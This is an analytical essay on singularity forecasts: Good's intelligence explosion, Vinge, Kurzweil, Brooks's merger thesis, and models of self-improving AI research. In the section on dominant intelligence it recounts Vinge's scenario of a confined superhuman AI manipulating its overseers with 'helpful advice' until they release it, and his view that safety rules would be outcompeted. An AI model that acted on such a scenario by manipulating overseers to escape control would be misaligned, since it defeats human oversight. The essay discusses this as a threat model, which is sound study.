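# Whether the Singularity Is Far Off, and Whether Humans or Machines Will Be the Dominant Intelligence

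## What the singularity means and what is in dispute

The technological singularity is a supposed point or period when intelligence greater than that of unaided humans changes the world in ways people cannot now foresee. That intelligence might be a computer, a network or a person with machine parts. Forecasts of its arrival range from "already" to "never". One common position is that the singularity is far off but certain to come, and that by then people will have made themselves part machine or been replaced by new kinds of robots. Opponents reply that people choose where technology goes, and that it has no course of its own.

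The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary. The mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled one of their conversations in *John von Neumann*. They had discussed the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam's sentence does not mention thinking machines. He paraphrased the conversation, without quotation marks, and did not say which of the two men had used the term. However, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) presents the sentence as von Neumann's own statement in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*.

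### Three meanings of the word

The oldest modern meaning of the singularity is runaway self-improvement. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". The process is usually called recursive self-improvement: AI makes better AI, which is then better still at making AI. The intelligence explosion is the runaway growth that would result. In this sense, the singularity starts when machines take over the design of machines.

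In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He first noticed the problem among science-fiction writers, who found that their most careful extrapolations soon ran into something unknowable. In a 1995 interview held in Elon University's archive of predictions, he said he chose the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". He attributed this to the arrival of minds greater than human. He thought that von Neumann had probably meant only ordinary progress, and that such progress, however fast, would bring a glut of technical riches but no singularity.

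It is debatable how much people could predict after the singularity. For example, a spectator cannot predict the next move of a chess program that plays better than any human, but can be confident that it will beat a human opponent.

Kurzweil uses the word for the steep part of a smooth curve, "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid" that it transforms human life for good. The claim behind this is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Suppose that the first decade of this century brings twenty years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and each later decade twice as much as the one before. The ten decades then add up to

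20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240 = 20,460

years' worth, which is about the figure of twenty thousand that Kurzweil gives for the century. Nothing in the sum becomes infinite. Mathematicians speak of a singularity where a quantity outgrows every limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero, whereas an exponential curve has a finite value at every date. Kurzweil grants this, and says that the break in history will be a matter of how things look to people without enhancements. There is a further difficulty that Kurzweil does not raise in the chapter. He writes that technology is reaching the "knee" of the curve, where growth becomes noticeable, but an exponential has no knee of its own. The bend moves whenever someone redraws the graph on a different scale, so the curve alone cannot tell anyone when the period begins.

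Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI who favours the explosion meaning, observed that the modest versions of these three ideas support one another while the strong versions conflict. He gives the example of a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Such a forecast assumes that people can predict what much greater minds will do, which Vinge denied. It also assumes that progress stays on its old curve after machines take over the design work, though Good's argument implies that it should speed up sharply. Popular accounts often miss the conflict. *Waiting for the Rapture*, the introduction to a 2008 special issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, moves within a few lines from machines that breed smarter machines in weeks or days to an "event horizon" that nobody can see past.

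In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) concluded that all careful accounts of the singularity share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This fits Vinge well but Kurzweil less well, since Kurzweil thinks any discontinuity is only apparent to observers. Eden also found that the accounts disagree on whether the singularity is an event or a period.

Whether a given year falls before or during the singularity can depend on what the word means. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, and described it as one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. If the word means rapid exponential change, 2026 can count as "during". Someone who follows Vinge could agree with Altman about how far and how fast AI has advanced and still put 2026 "before", arguing that no machine yet surpasses people in all areas and that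 forecasts for the next few years still have some value.

### Machines, enhanced people and copied minds

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Some writers also require it to have a body. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, described the goal as a freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities, and expected it by 2040.

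A superintelligence far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Vinge distinguished a weak form from a strong one. A weakly superhuman mind works like a human mind, but faster. At a million times the speed, it would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind from a human one. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was only about the weak form.

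Neither achievement is a singularity by itself. In *The Singularity* (Zorpette, Horgan and others, 2008), the special report that includes the IEEE Spectrum introduction, the computer designer Jeff Hawkins expected machines more intelligent than humans, perhaps soon, but said there would be no runaway growth. He argued that intelligence depends largely on experience and training, and that exponential growth always runs into limits of matter, energy and time.

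Greater intelligence could also come from changing people. Vinge called this intelligence amplification and thought it would probably be easier to achieve than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. A cyborg is a person whose body or brain includes working machine parts. People with cochlear implants, which send sound to the hearing nerve as electrical signals, already fit that definition, so the existence of cyborgs shows little about superhuman intelligence. A brain-computer interface links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. In the same IEEE Spectrum report, the science writer John Horgan described monkeys that had learned to control robotic arms through chips in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. Merger is the much larger step of joining human and machine minds or bodies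 until nobody can clearly tell them apart.

Mind uploading means copying the workings of a particular brain into a computer so that the person's mind runs there. It requires more than human-level AI does, because an upload has to reproduce a specific person's memories and character, while an engineer could build a capable machine without understanding any one brain. Machine successors are artificial beings that take over the leading role on Earth from humans, and they need not copy anyone. Moravec described the robots of the 2040s as humanity's "evolutionary heirs".

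Eden found that much of the public dispute comes from confusing the AI singularity with the singularity of enhanced people. Writers often describe the first as a threat to human existence and usually describe the second as an escape from disease and ageing. People who seem to disagree about whether to fear the singularity may therefore be talking about different things.

Technological determinism is the view that human choices cannot much alter the course of technology. The view can be stronger or weaker. Vinge was a determinist about whether the singularity comes, but left some room for choice about how it comes. He held that if the singularity can happen it will, because whoever automates first gains too great an advantage for any ban to hold. He also held that people are free to set the initial conditions, and compared them to someone who starts an avalanche.

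### What it takes to be the dominant intelligence

In *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*, a review of books by Kurzweil and Moravec, Casti (1999) summed up their thesis as the approaching end of humans as the "leading intellectual force on this planet". Nine years later, in the IEEE Spectrum report, he described the singularity as the end of human supremacy and the appearance of a new species. The first description is about ability and the second is about power, but writers on the subject switch between the two without saying so.

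A dominant intelligence, in the sense that matters here, is the kind of mind whose decisions settle what happens to the rest. Three tests bear on it:

- Performance: who does intellectual work best?
- Control: who holds the resources and makes the decisions that take effect?
- Goals: who sets the ends that the work and the decisions serve?

Chess shows that a machine can pass one of these tests and fail the others. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and so passed the test of performance in that one field. But people still owned the machine, decided when it played and could switch it off, and its programmers gave it the aim of winning. The same could be true in every field. Vinge imagined a "willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's capabilities in every way, which spends a small part of its time on the owner's wishes. It would pass the test of performance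 everywhere and fail the other two. Human institutions also separate knowledge from control, as when ministers direct scientists who know far more than they do.

One party can also have control while another sets the goals. A pension fund manager decides where the money goes, but those decisions have to serve the savers' retirement. If AI systems ran companies and ministries on instructions that people had written and could rewrite, people would still set the goals even though the machines held much of the control.

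Vinge did not expect a machine that began as a willing slave to remain one. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and argued that the prisoner would eventually give "helpful advice" that led to release. He thought that building rules into the machine's mind would not work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. These are reasons to think that machines that perform best will tend to gain control, but they depend on claims about how prisoners, guards and competitors would behave. Those claims need separate evidence, beyond a demonstration that machines do the best work.

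Merging humans with machines makes the tests harder to apply, because they only work if someone can tell the two apart. If a person's decisions come partly from a chip, there may be no clear answer to whether the human or the machine made them.

### Four separate questions

The dispute over the singularity is about four questions: when it will come, by what route, whether people can avoid it, and who will be in charge afterwards. An answer to one does not settle the others. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told IEEE Spectrum that he doubted the singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries, but that if it did happen, humans would no longer be the highest sentient beings on the planet. In the same report, the roboticist Rodney Brooks also expected slower progress than the enthusiasts did, but he thought people would stay a step ahead of their machines by building the same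 technology into themselves. Kurzweil and Moravec both expected the singularity in the first half of this century. Kurzweil expected humans and machines to merge into a civilisation that he still calls human, while Moravec expected robots to inherit the Earth.

The questions are logically independent, but facts about one can still affect the answer to another. An early singularity would leave less time for governments to act and for brain-computer interfaces to catch up with AI.

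| View | When | Route | Avoidable? | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later, through merger (Brooks) | Gradually, and probably not before 2030 | People take in machine parts as robots improve | Expected in time | People, by then part machine |
| Near, through merger (Kurzweil) | About 2045 | Human and machine intelligence join | No | A merged civilisation |
| Near, by any of several routes (Vinge) | By 2030 | AI, networks, interfaces or biology | No, but people set the initial conditions | Superhuman minds |
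| Machine successors (Moravec) | Human-level robots by 2040 | Robotics | Expected to follow from progress in robotics | Machines, as humanity's heirs |
| People decide | No fixed date | Whatever people choose to build | Yes | People, if they use the choice |
| No runaway (Hawkins) | Never | Capable machines without an explosion | Does not arise | Left open |

The claim that the singularity is inevitable is separate from the claim that it is distant, though people often make both. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil as holding that the singularity is "not just likely but inevitable", and also that it is coming soon. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagreed on both points in *The Singularity Is Far*, arguing that superintelligent AI and uploaded brains are possible a century from now but less likely than enthusiasts suppose. A person could also think the singularity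 is near but avoidable, if they believe that companies could build a superintelligence within a few years and that governments could stop them.

The claim that the singularity is far off and the claim that it is inevitable need different support. Slow progress in a laboratory is evidence for a distant date but has no bearing on whether the singularity is certain to happen. If anything, a longer wait makes inevitability harder to defend, because it leaves more time for a war, a law or a technical dead end to prevent it. Inevitability is also much harder to test, because a forecaster whose predicted year passes without a singularity was wrong about the year but can still say that it is bound to come.

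## The view that it is far off and comes through merger with machines

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, expects machines to reach human intelligence one day, but probably not for a very long time. He does not expect them to take over, because he thinks people will be part machine by then. He made the case in *People are Morphing into Machines* (2000), a short essay for the website Edge, then in a book, *Flesh and Machines* (2002), and again in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008), his article for the IEEE Spectrum report on the singularity. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

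1. Humans are machines, so a machine with human-level intelligence is possible in principle.
2. Such machines will come gradually, over many generations of products.
3. Meanwhile, people will put the same technology into their own bodies.
4. By the time robots could take over, no purely human population will remain for them to take over from, and the merged people will be ahead of the pure robots.

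### Possible in principle, but with something missing

Brooks describes the human body as a mass of molecules that interact according to the rules of physics and chemistry, and he calls anything of that kind a machine. An exact copy of a person would therefore think and feel as the person does. A slightly different copy could too, since every newborn child differs from everyone before it and still grows into a thinking creature. Brooks argues that anyone who accepts one small change has to accept further changes, up to something made of silicon and steel that works as a human does.

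That last step in the argument is the weakest, because a long series of small changes could remove something essential without anyone noticing when. *Flesh and Machines: The Mere Assertions of Rodney Brooks*, a chapter published by O'Reilly, attacks Brooks for asserting that people are machines without showing it, and he concedes that the dispute comes down to "core sets of unshakable beliefs". But most of that dispute is about emotions and consciousness. The merger argument does not need claims about either, because a robot that could outwit people would be a threat to them whether or not it felt anything.

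In 2002 Brooks thought researchers were missing an idea he called "the juice". He meant some mathematics of living systems, as powerful as the theory of computation and just as easy to understand once found. He compared the situation to a simulation of falling objects that leaves out mass. The objects would fall correctly, since mass doesn't affect how they fall, but their collisions would be wrong however much computing power the programmer added. He also allowed that people might not be clever enough to find the idea. His colleague Patrick Winston used to tell students about a pet raccoon that was very good with its hands, and pointed out that nobody expects raccoons to build a robot raccoon.

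Kurzweil (2002), in his *Review of Flesh and Machines*, noted that he and Brooks both expected computers to match the brain's computing power within a couple of decades. They disagreed about software. Brooks complained that Kurzweil had no recipe for it, and Kurzweil answered that engineers would get one by working out how the brain does things. This disagreement explains much of the difference between their predicted dates.

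Later progress has weakened part of Brooks's case for a missing idea. He listed general object recognition among the problems that might need one. He also considered whether neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, might work better with five layers instead of the usual three, but suspected they would not. Yet he reports in his August 2026 essay, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, that "deep" networks, those with many layers, took over image labelling in 2012. Researchers achieved this by enlarging a kind of system that Brooks already knew. Something may still be missing elsewhere, but this example makes slow progress a poor sign that a new principle is needed.

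### "A period, not an event"

Brooks does not think that an artificial general intelligence will spring to life one day in a laboratory. In his article for Zorpette and Horgan's report, he wrote that machines will become more intelligent generation by generation, driven by the usual economic and social forces, so that the singularity will be "a period, not an event". He named four abilities that any true AGI would need:

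- the object recognition of a two-year-old
- the language of a four-year-old
- the manual dexterity of a six-year-old
- the social understanding of an eight-year-old

He thought that a machine with all four might take ten years to build, or a hundred.

In Brooks's argument, gradual arrival gives people time to react. In an interview for Salon's *Flesh, robots and God* (2002), he said that people would build robots one after another over the next few decades, keep the features they liked and put controls into any "uppity" ones. He compared the fear that a lone genius will build a monster to the fear that someone will build a 747 in the backyard.

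The 747 comparison works against the idea of a lone genius building a dangerous machine, but a large company could build one, as Boeing built the 747. The hope that people will correct each generation of robots depends on the faults of one generation showing up before the next arrives. That is reasonable to expect while people design the robots, but less so if Good was right that machines will take over the design, because generations could then follow one another faster than anyone could study them. Brooks assumes this will not happen, and the remark about ordinary economic forces is not an argument against it.

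### How people become part machine

In 2000, Brooks noted that thousands of people had cochlear implants and that the first trials of chips in the eyes of blind people were under way. A researcher in his laboratory who had lost both legs had walked on prototype robotic legs from the knees down. Brooks expected the first decades of the century to be a "moral battleground" over such changes. He thought some cultures would accept them sooner than others, but that human nature would eventually lead to widespread adoption, which only a catastrophe on the scale of an asteroid strike might prevent.

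In *How will computation and communication change our everyday lives, again?*, Brooks (2002) argued that medicine would probably pay for the early work on implants, because patients need them. Healthy people would then want them too, as happened with plastic surgery. They might begin with an implant for typing by thought, and later get one that sends information from the network into the brain.

In MIT Technology Review's *Toward a Brain-Internet Link* (2003), he described wanting a wireless Internet connection in his head when he could not remember who sang "La Bamba". He thought that ordinary people might be comfortable with one by 2020. He argued that the components already existed. Researchers had steered rats left and right by stimulating the part of the brain that receives signals from the whiskers, other rats had moved a robot arm by brain activity alone, and a few paralysed people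 could control computers in a similar way.

These experiments support Brooks's prediction less than he suggested. A cue to turn left or right carries very little information, and the rat's brain already has a place for it. To put the name "Ritchie Valens" into someone's mind, an engineer would have to know how that particular brain stores names. Brooks did say that the field needed a better understanding of the regions that deal with meaning, but he treated this as a detail that would be filled in by 2020, and it may be most of the problem.

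Brooks's idea of merger also includes biology. *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control*, a web page at Stanford, quotes a later passage of the book in which he expects people to redesign their bodies through their genes as freely as they now redesign machines. He concludes that we need not worry about robots taking over from us, since "we will be taking over from ourselves".

### Brooks's dates

Brooks has pushed back his estimate for human-level machines over the years. In the 2008 article he strongly suspected that they would not arrive before 2030. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), he put them well over a hundred years away. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has promised to review every year until 2050. He reviewed them again in mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, and left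 the most distant ones unchanged.

| Said in | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | A person's mind copied into a machine | Perhaps not for three or four hundred years |
| 2003 | Internet implants for ordinary people | By 2020 |
| 2008 | Human-level AI | Not before 2030 |
| 2017 | Machines as intelligent and conscious as humans | In well over 100 years |
| 2017 | Machines as intelligent and conscious as dogs | In perhaps 50 to 100 years |
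| 2018 | A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 |
| 2018 | A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 |

Brooks's 2008 and 2017 statements do not strictly contradict each other, since "not before 2030" is only a lower limit. He also reworded the 2017 question to ask about consciousness as well as intelligence, which sets a higher bar. Still, in 2008 he thought ten years might be enough for the four abilities, and in 2017 he ruled out anything under a century.

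His dates are late partly because he judges machines by what animals and small children can do. He told the writer Martin Ford that nobody had anything nearly as good as an insect. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he pointed out that a four-year-old can walk into a strange house, open doors with unfamiliar handles and climb the stairs, and that no robot had shown it could do the same. This is a fair test of a household robot but a doubtful test of how near the singularity is, because a machine would not need to climb stairs to design better machines. Chatbots also surpassed four-year-olds at language long ago.

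Predicting that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date is also cautious. The prediction fails only if the event happens before that date, and each year without it counts in the prediction's favour, so a good record of such predictions shows little more than that Brooks is right to distrust hype.

The merger argument depends more on whether implants arrive before superhuman machines than on when either arrives. In 2003 Brooks expected Internet implants by 2020, and in 2008 he still expected people to merge with their robots before any separate superhuman intelligence appeared. But 2020 passed without ordinary people getting the implants. His 2018 list covers self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, but not implants. The later dates for robots give implants more time to arrive first, but only if those dates are right.

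### Four time scales

The August 2026 essay is Brooks's most general argument for expecting slow change. Brooks thinks people make wild predictions because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds.

A new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. The first mathematical model of a neuron dates from 1943, and the version used in today's networks from about 1960. Language models like those behind ChatGPT arrived about sixty years after that. Once an idea works, researchers often rush to build on it and improvements come every six months or so, which observers mistake for the normal pace.

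Hype can build within months. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, but a year later almost all the AI advertising he saw on them was for agents. He remembers similar excitement about expert systems, the metaverse and trousers with nanotechnology in them.

Software typically takes twenty years or more to spread, even though copies cost nothing, because businesses are slow to change how they work. Hardware takes longer. Brooks first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987. In 2026 the leading American company, Waymo, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.

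Technologies that reshaped the world economy, such as domestic electricity and container shipping, each needed more than fifty years of continuous large-scale deployment.

This is a useful caution against assuming that a technology will soon transform the world because it works in a demonstration. But Brooks chose the examples, and some technologies have spread faster than he expected. In his January scorecard he admitted that he had not foreseen how quickly launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would grow. They had increased by 38% a year for eight years.

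A reader asked Brooks under the essay whether generative AI might be shortening these cycles to perhaps ten years. Brooks answered that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made about every one of his examples. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but it does not address the specific reason to think AI could be different. People did the research in all of his examples. If machines did it, the ten to twenty years that an idea needs might shrink, and the history of Unix or electricity cannot rule that out.

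Brooks's fifty years are relevant if the singularity means a transformation of everyday life, because that has to wait for deployment. But if it means an intelligence explosion, it could begin inside a few laboratories, long before most businesses had changed anything.

### Hofstadter and Moore

Two other sceptics in Zorpette and Horgan's report also considered the singularity far off, but their arguments didn't involve merger. Douglas Hofstadter thought life and intelligence were far more complex than the enthusiasts believe, so he doubted that the singularity would come in the next couple of centuries.

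Hofstadter has since abandoned that timetable. In a 2023 interview, summarised in Lifeboat Foundation's *Gödel, Escher, Bach author Doug Hofstadter on why today's AI terrifies him*, he said he had once thought AI would take hundreds of years and had never imagined computers rivalling humans so soon. A forum post, *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, quotes him comparing his terror to the approach of a tsunami. He thought it conceivable that AI would destroy humanity. If it did not, he thought humans might become insignificant beside it and understand it as little as cockroaches understand humans. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he had voiced such fears in private since at least 2014, though he went on criticising early language models in public.

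Hofstadter's alarm is only one person's reaction, but his change of view is significant because he gave up his reason for the distant date as well as the date itself. He had based his estimate of two centuries on the complexity of the human mind, which he said now seemed to him less complex than when he wrote his best-known books. His opinion of the outcome hardly changed, since he had already said in 2008 that humans would lose their place as the highest sentient beings. He did not share Brooks's faith in merger, so a nearer date meant that he expected this loss sooner.

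Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder after whom Moore's law is named, called himself a sceptic and thought that the singularity was unlikely, "at least for a long time". He said he did not know why he felt that way, but suggested that it might be because people can manipulate their fingers. He could not see machines reaching that overall level of complexity, even if they became intellectually more capable than humans. Brooks still thinks much the same about hands, and predicts that the dexterity of working robots will be "pathetic" beyond 2036. But Moore's objection leaves open most of what Vinge meant by the singularity, because machines that surpassed people intellectually could change the world a great deal while people still did the work that needs fingers.

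### Would everyone adopt implants?

Brooks told Salon that a wireless Internet implant was "fairly inevitable". Of his several reasons, medical need is the strongest, but it applies only to patients. He has also often said that his own generation, the baby boomers, will want replacements for ageing eyes, ears and nerves, and that baby boomers get what they demand.

His case that healthy people will get implants relies on their wanting them. According to The Irish Times' *Quality of human life to improve when meek robots inherit the earth*, his one-word answer to anyone who finds brain implants abhorrent is "botox". Nobody would have expected people to inject a poison into their faces. Michael Dertouzos (1999), also at MIT, took the opposite view in *Brain Implants*. He granted that people have plastic surgery for silly reasons but thought that any sensible person would hesitate to tamper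 with the body's core. Botox does show that disgust can fade, but an injection wears off within months, while the implants that Horgan described for IEEE Spectrum need holes in the skull and carry a risk of infection and brain damage. Most people have also never had Botox, so even a popular procedure can fail to reach the majority.

Competition could spread the technology to people who do not want it. Brooks's example is the SAT, the American university entrance test. At first the authorities would have to stop pupils from using their implants during the test, much as the Olympics ban steroids. Soon an implant might be "virtually mandatory" for anyone hoping to do well in a new Internet version. Each pupil who had one would raise the score the others needed, so even parents who hated the idea would pay for the operation.

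But it is unclear why the ban would end. Sport still bans steroids, and Brooks himself later predicted an "Augmented Olympics", presumably alongside the ordinary kind, in *The Robot Invasion Is Coming—and That's a Good Thing* (Discover, 2010). Schools could likewise hold separate tests. An implant would also have to be better than a phone or a pair of glasses that gives the same information without surgery. At work, employers would have to prefer a person with an implant to a machine alone. The economist Robin Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's 2017 feature, expected computers as capable as brains to displace people from almost all jobs because they would be cheaper. If so, few people would have a work-related reason to get an implant.

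It seems safe to say that some people will adopt some implants, as they already have. Brooks's conclusion requires far more people to merge with machines. If only a tenth of the population did, the other nine-tenths would still be an "us" for robots to take over from, and they would also have the augmented people to worry about.

### Would merged people stay ahead?

Brooks thinks merged people will "always be a step ahead" because they will take the technology used to build robots into their own heads and bodies. They would then have everything the robots have, plus a human brain. If an unaided person has ability H and the best separate machine has ability A, a merged person has A + H, which is always more than A.

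The sum holds only if people get each new technology as soon as the machines do. Suppose instead that implants lag ten years behind, because of clinical trials and surgery, and that machine ability doubles every two years, the rate that Brooks gives in his book for the speed of computers. Ten years is five doublings, so an implant would have 1/32 of the ability of the newest machine. The merged person is then ahead only while

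H + A/32 > A, which means A < 32H/31, or about 1.03H.

The lead would disappear almost as soon as separate machines passed an unaided person. The 3% is only an illustration, because real ability is not a single number and does not rise in proportion to computer speed. A shorter delay would preserve the lead for longer, but any fixed delay would eventually end it if machines kept improving at a steady rate.

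Brooks could reply that his implant is a wireless link, and that an old link can still reach the newest machine. This answers the problem of delay well, but it leaves most of the ability outside the head. The person would consult a machine much as people now consult their phones, no faster than the brain can absorb the answers. The person would outperform the machine only if human judgement still improved on what the machine would do alone. Even in the most favourable case, where the two abilities simply add up, the human share shrinks as the machine improves, and the brain contributes 1% of the total once the machine's ability is 99 times the human's.

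His own time scales weaken his case for merger. He holds that hardware spreads more slowly than software. An implant is hardware that needs a surgeon, while a better AI model can run immediately on existing computers, so by his reasoning merged people should fall behind AI.

*How humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ambitious defence. It asks what would happen if everyone at Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, had an implant that made them better at designing implants. Recursive self-improvement would then happen in people instead of machines. This could speed up implant development enormously if anyone can make the first one, which would have to raise general intelligence and not just restore a lost function. But cleverer engineers could also design better separate machines, which could be put to use without waiting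 for surgery.

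## The view that it is near or already under way

People who expect the singularity soon usually rely on one of two arguments. Good argued that machines would take over the design of machines and then improve faster and faster. Kurzweil argues that technology has always been speeding up, and that this trend will reach human-level AI around 2029. Either argument could fail without the other, since Good's doesn't depend on a long historical trend or Kurzweil's on a moment when machines take over the research.

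### Good's intelligence explosion

Good called the machine that would set off the explosion "ultraintelligent" and thought that human intelligence would be "left far behind". Vinge quotes the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, including Good's claim that the machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

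In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wanted such a machine to be built and thought that human survival depended on building it early. He guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of today's AI. He also thought it would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, but it did not.

According to Good, the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises do not guarantee it. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, with the improvement halving each time. Every new machine is better than its designer, yet the total gain never reaches 22%. Whether there is an explosion depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

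### The condition for runaway growth

Economists have a standard equation for this. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI. Leaving out a constant, it is

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the ability of AI, for example how much research a given computer can do in a day, and R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder the next improvement becomes as AI gets better.

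While people do the research, R depends on how many researchers the laboratories hire. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, R rises in proportion to A. The right-hand side then becomes A^(λ−β), again apart from a constant, so growth speeds up only if λ exceeds β. Epoch AI writes the ratio λ/β as r, so the condition is r > 1.

Suppose AI takes 12 months to double in ability the first time. The table shows what happens if each later doubling takes 80%, 100% or 125% as long as the one before.

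| Each doubling takes | Condition | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% as long as the last | λ > β | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 | 54 months |
| As long as the last | λ = β | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 125% as long as the last | λ < β | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 | 33 years |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as able. In the 80% case, all the doublings there could ever be add up to

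12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months,

so the equation gives infinite ability after five years. This is a singularity in the mathematicians' sense, which Kurzweil's exponential curve is not. At 100% growth is exponential, and at 125% it slows down.

Slowing growth can still be fast. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through a case with r = 0.7, in which AI has just taken over all of its own research and doubles in ability in the first month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, each about 35% longer than the last. This counts as a fizzle under the equation, but AI would still become about thirty times as able within a year. A value of λ slightly below β therefore does not rule out an abrupt change.

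### Estimates of λ and β

Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers measure the effect of every change. The estimate of r was 0.83, just below 1, but with a standard error of 0.15 it does not rule out a value above 1. Forethought gives the central estimates for four other fields as 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. But each of these four came from a single data point, an average rate of progress over several years, and none was significantly above 1. Economists have estimated r at only about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole.

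Forethought concludes that r is probably above 1 for AI software. Epoch AI finds this plausible but does not think the data are strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone. Epoch AI's more cautious reading seems right, since the only detailed data series gave an estimate of r below 1. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also calls the data weak and the models badly specified, and argues for experiments designed to settle the question.

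The equation also treats research as pure thinking. AI researchers spend much of their time running experiments, which need computers, and a cleverer AI does not automatically have more computers. Suppose thinking and experiments count equally, so R is the square root of the product of A and C, where C is the fixed amount of computing power for experiments. R then rises only with the square root of A, and growth speeds up only if r is above 2, so the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition would no longer be enough.

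Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same computers. This has happened before, but nobody knows whether it would continue without new hardware. Epoch AI points out that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better chips let researchers try more complex ideas.

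Training also takes time. If every doubling needed a new three-month training run, the 80% series would reach that limit at the eighth doubling, about four years in. AI would then double every three months, which is sixteenfold growth a year but no longer an explosion. Forethought answers that training also gets more efficient, which it estimates happens twofold about every six months, and that a laboratory could use the gain to shorten its runs.

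### Can AI do the research?

Good assumed a machine better than people at everything, but the feedback needs only one that is good at AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that even a rather uncreative machine might be enough. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he concludes that most of the work is more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works, make it larger, see what breaks, fix it and make it larger again. New ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare.

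Clark gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. He gives 30% for 2027, because AI had not yet shown the kind of creativity he thinks some of the research needs. If no system can do this by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods lack something fundamental that people will have to invent.

When Clark wrote this in May 2026, he found AI's discoveries in mathematics only suggestive. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported in August that OpenAI's Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. So a lack of creativity is a weaker reason for doubt than it was in May. It is still a reason, because a mathematician can check a finished proof, while a laboratory may need months and a great deal of computing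 power to find out whether a research direction was good.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the claim that progress speeds up because each stage of technology provides the tools for building the next. His main evidence is the price of computing, which fell exponentially through five kinds of hardware, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. In 2005 he predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

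The physicist Theodore Modis objected, in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. Growth usually follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off as it approaches a ceiling. On the simplest S-curve, the growth rate is

g · (1 − A/K),

where g is the initial rate and K is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, growth still has 99% of its initial rate, so someone looking at the data could hardly tell the curve from an exponential. This is a problem for Kurzweil, because his data cannot rule out a ceiling. It is also a problem for anyone who says that the ceiling is close.

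Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but says that a new one replaces it when it reaches its limits, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. This is an accurate history of computing, but it is not a law, because it depends on another technology being ready each time.

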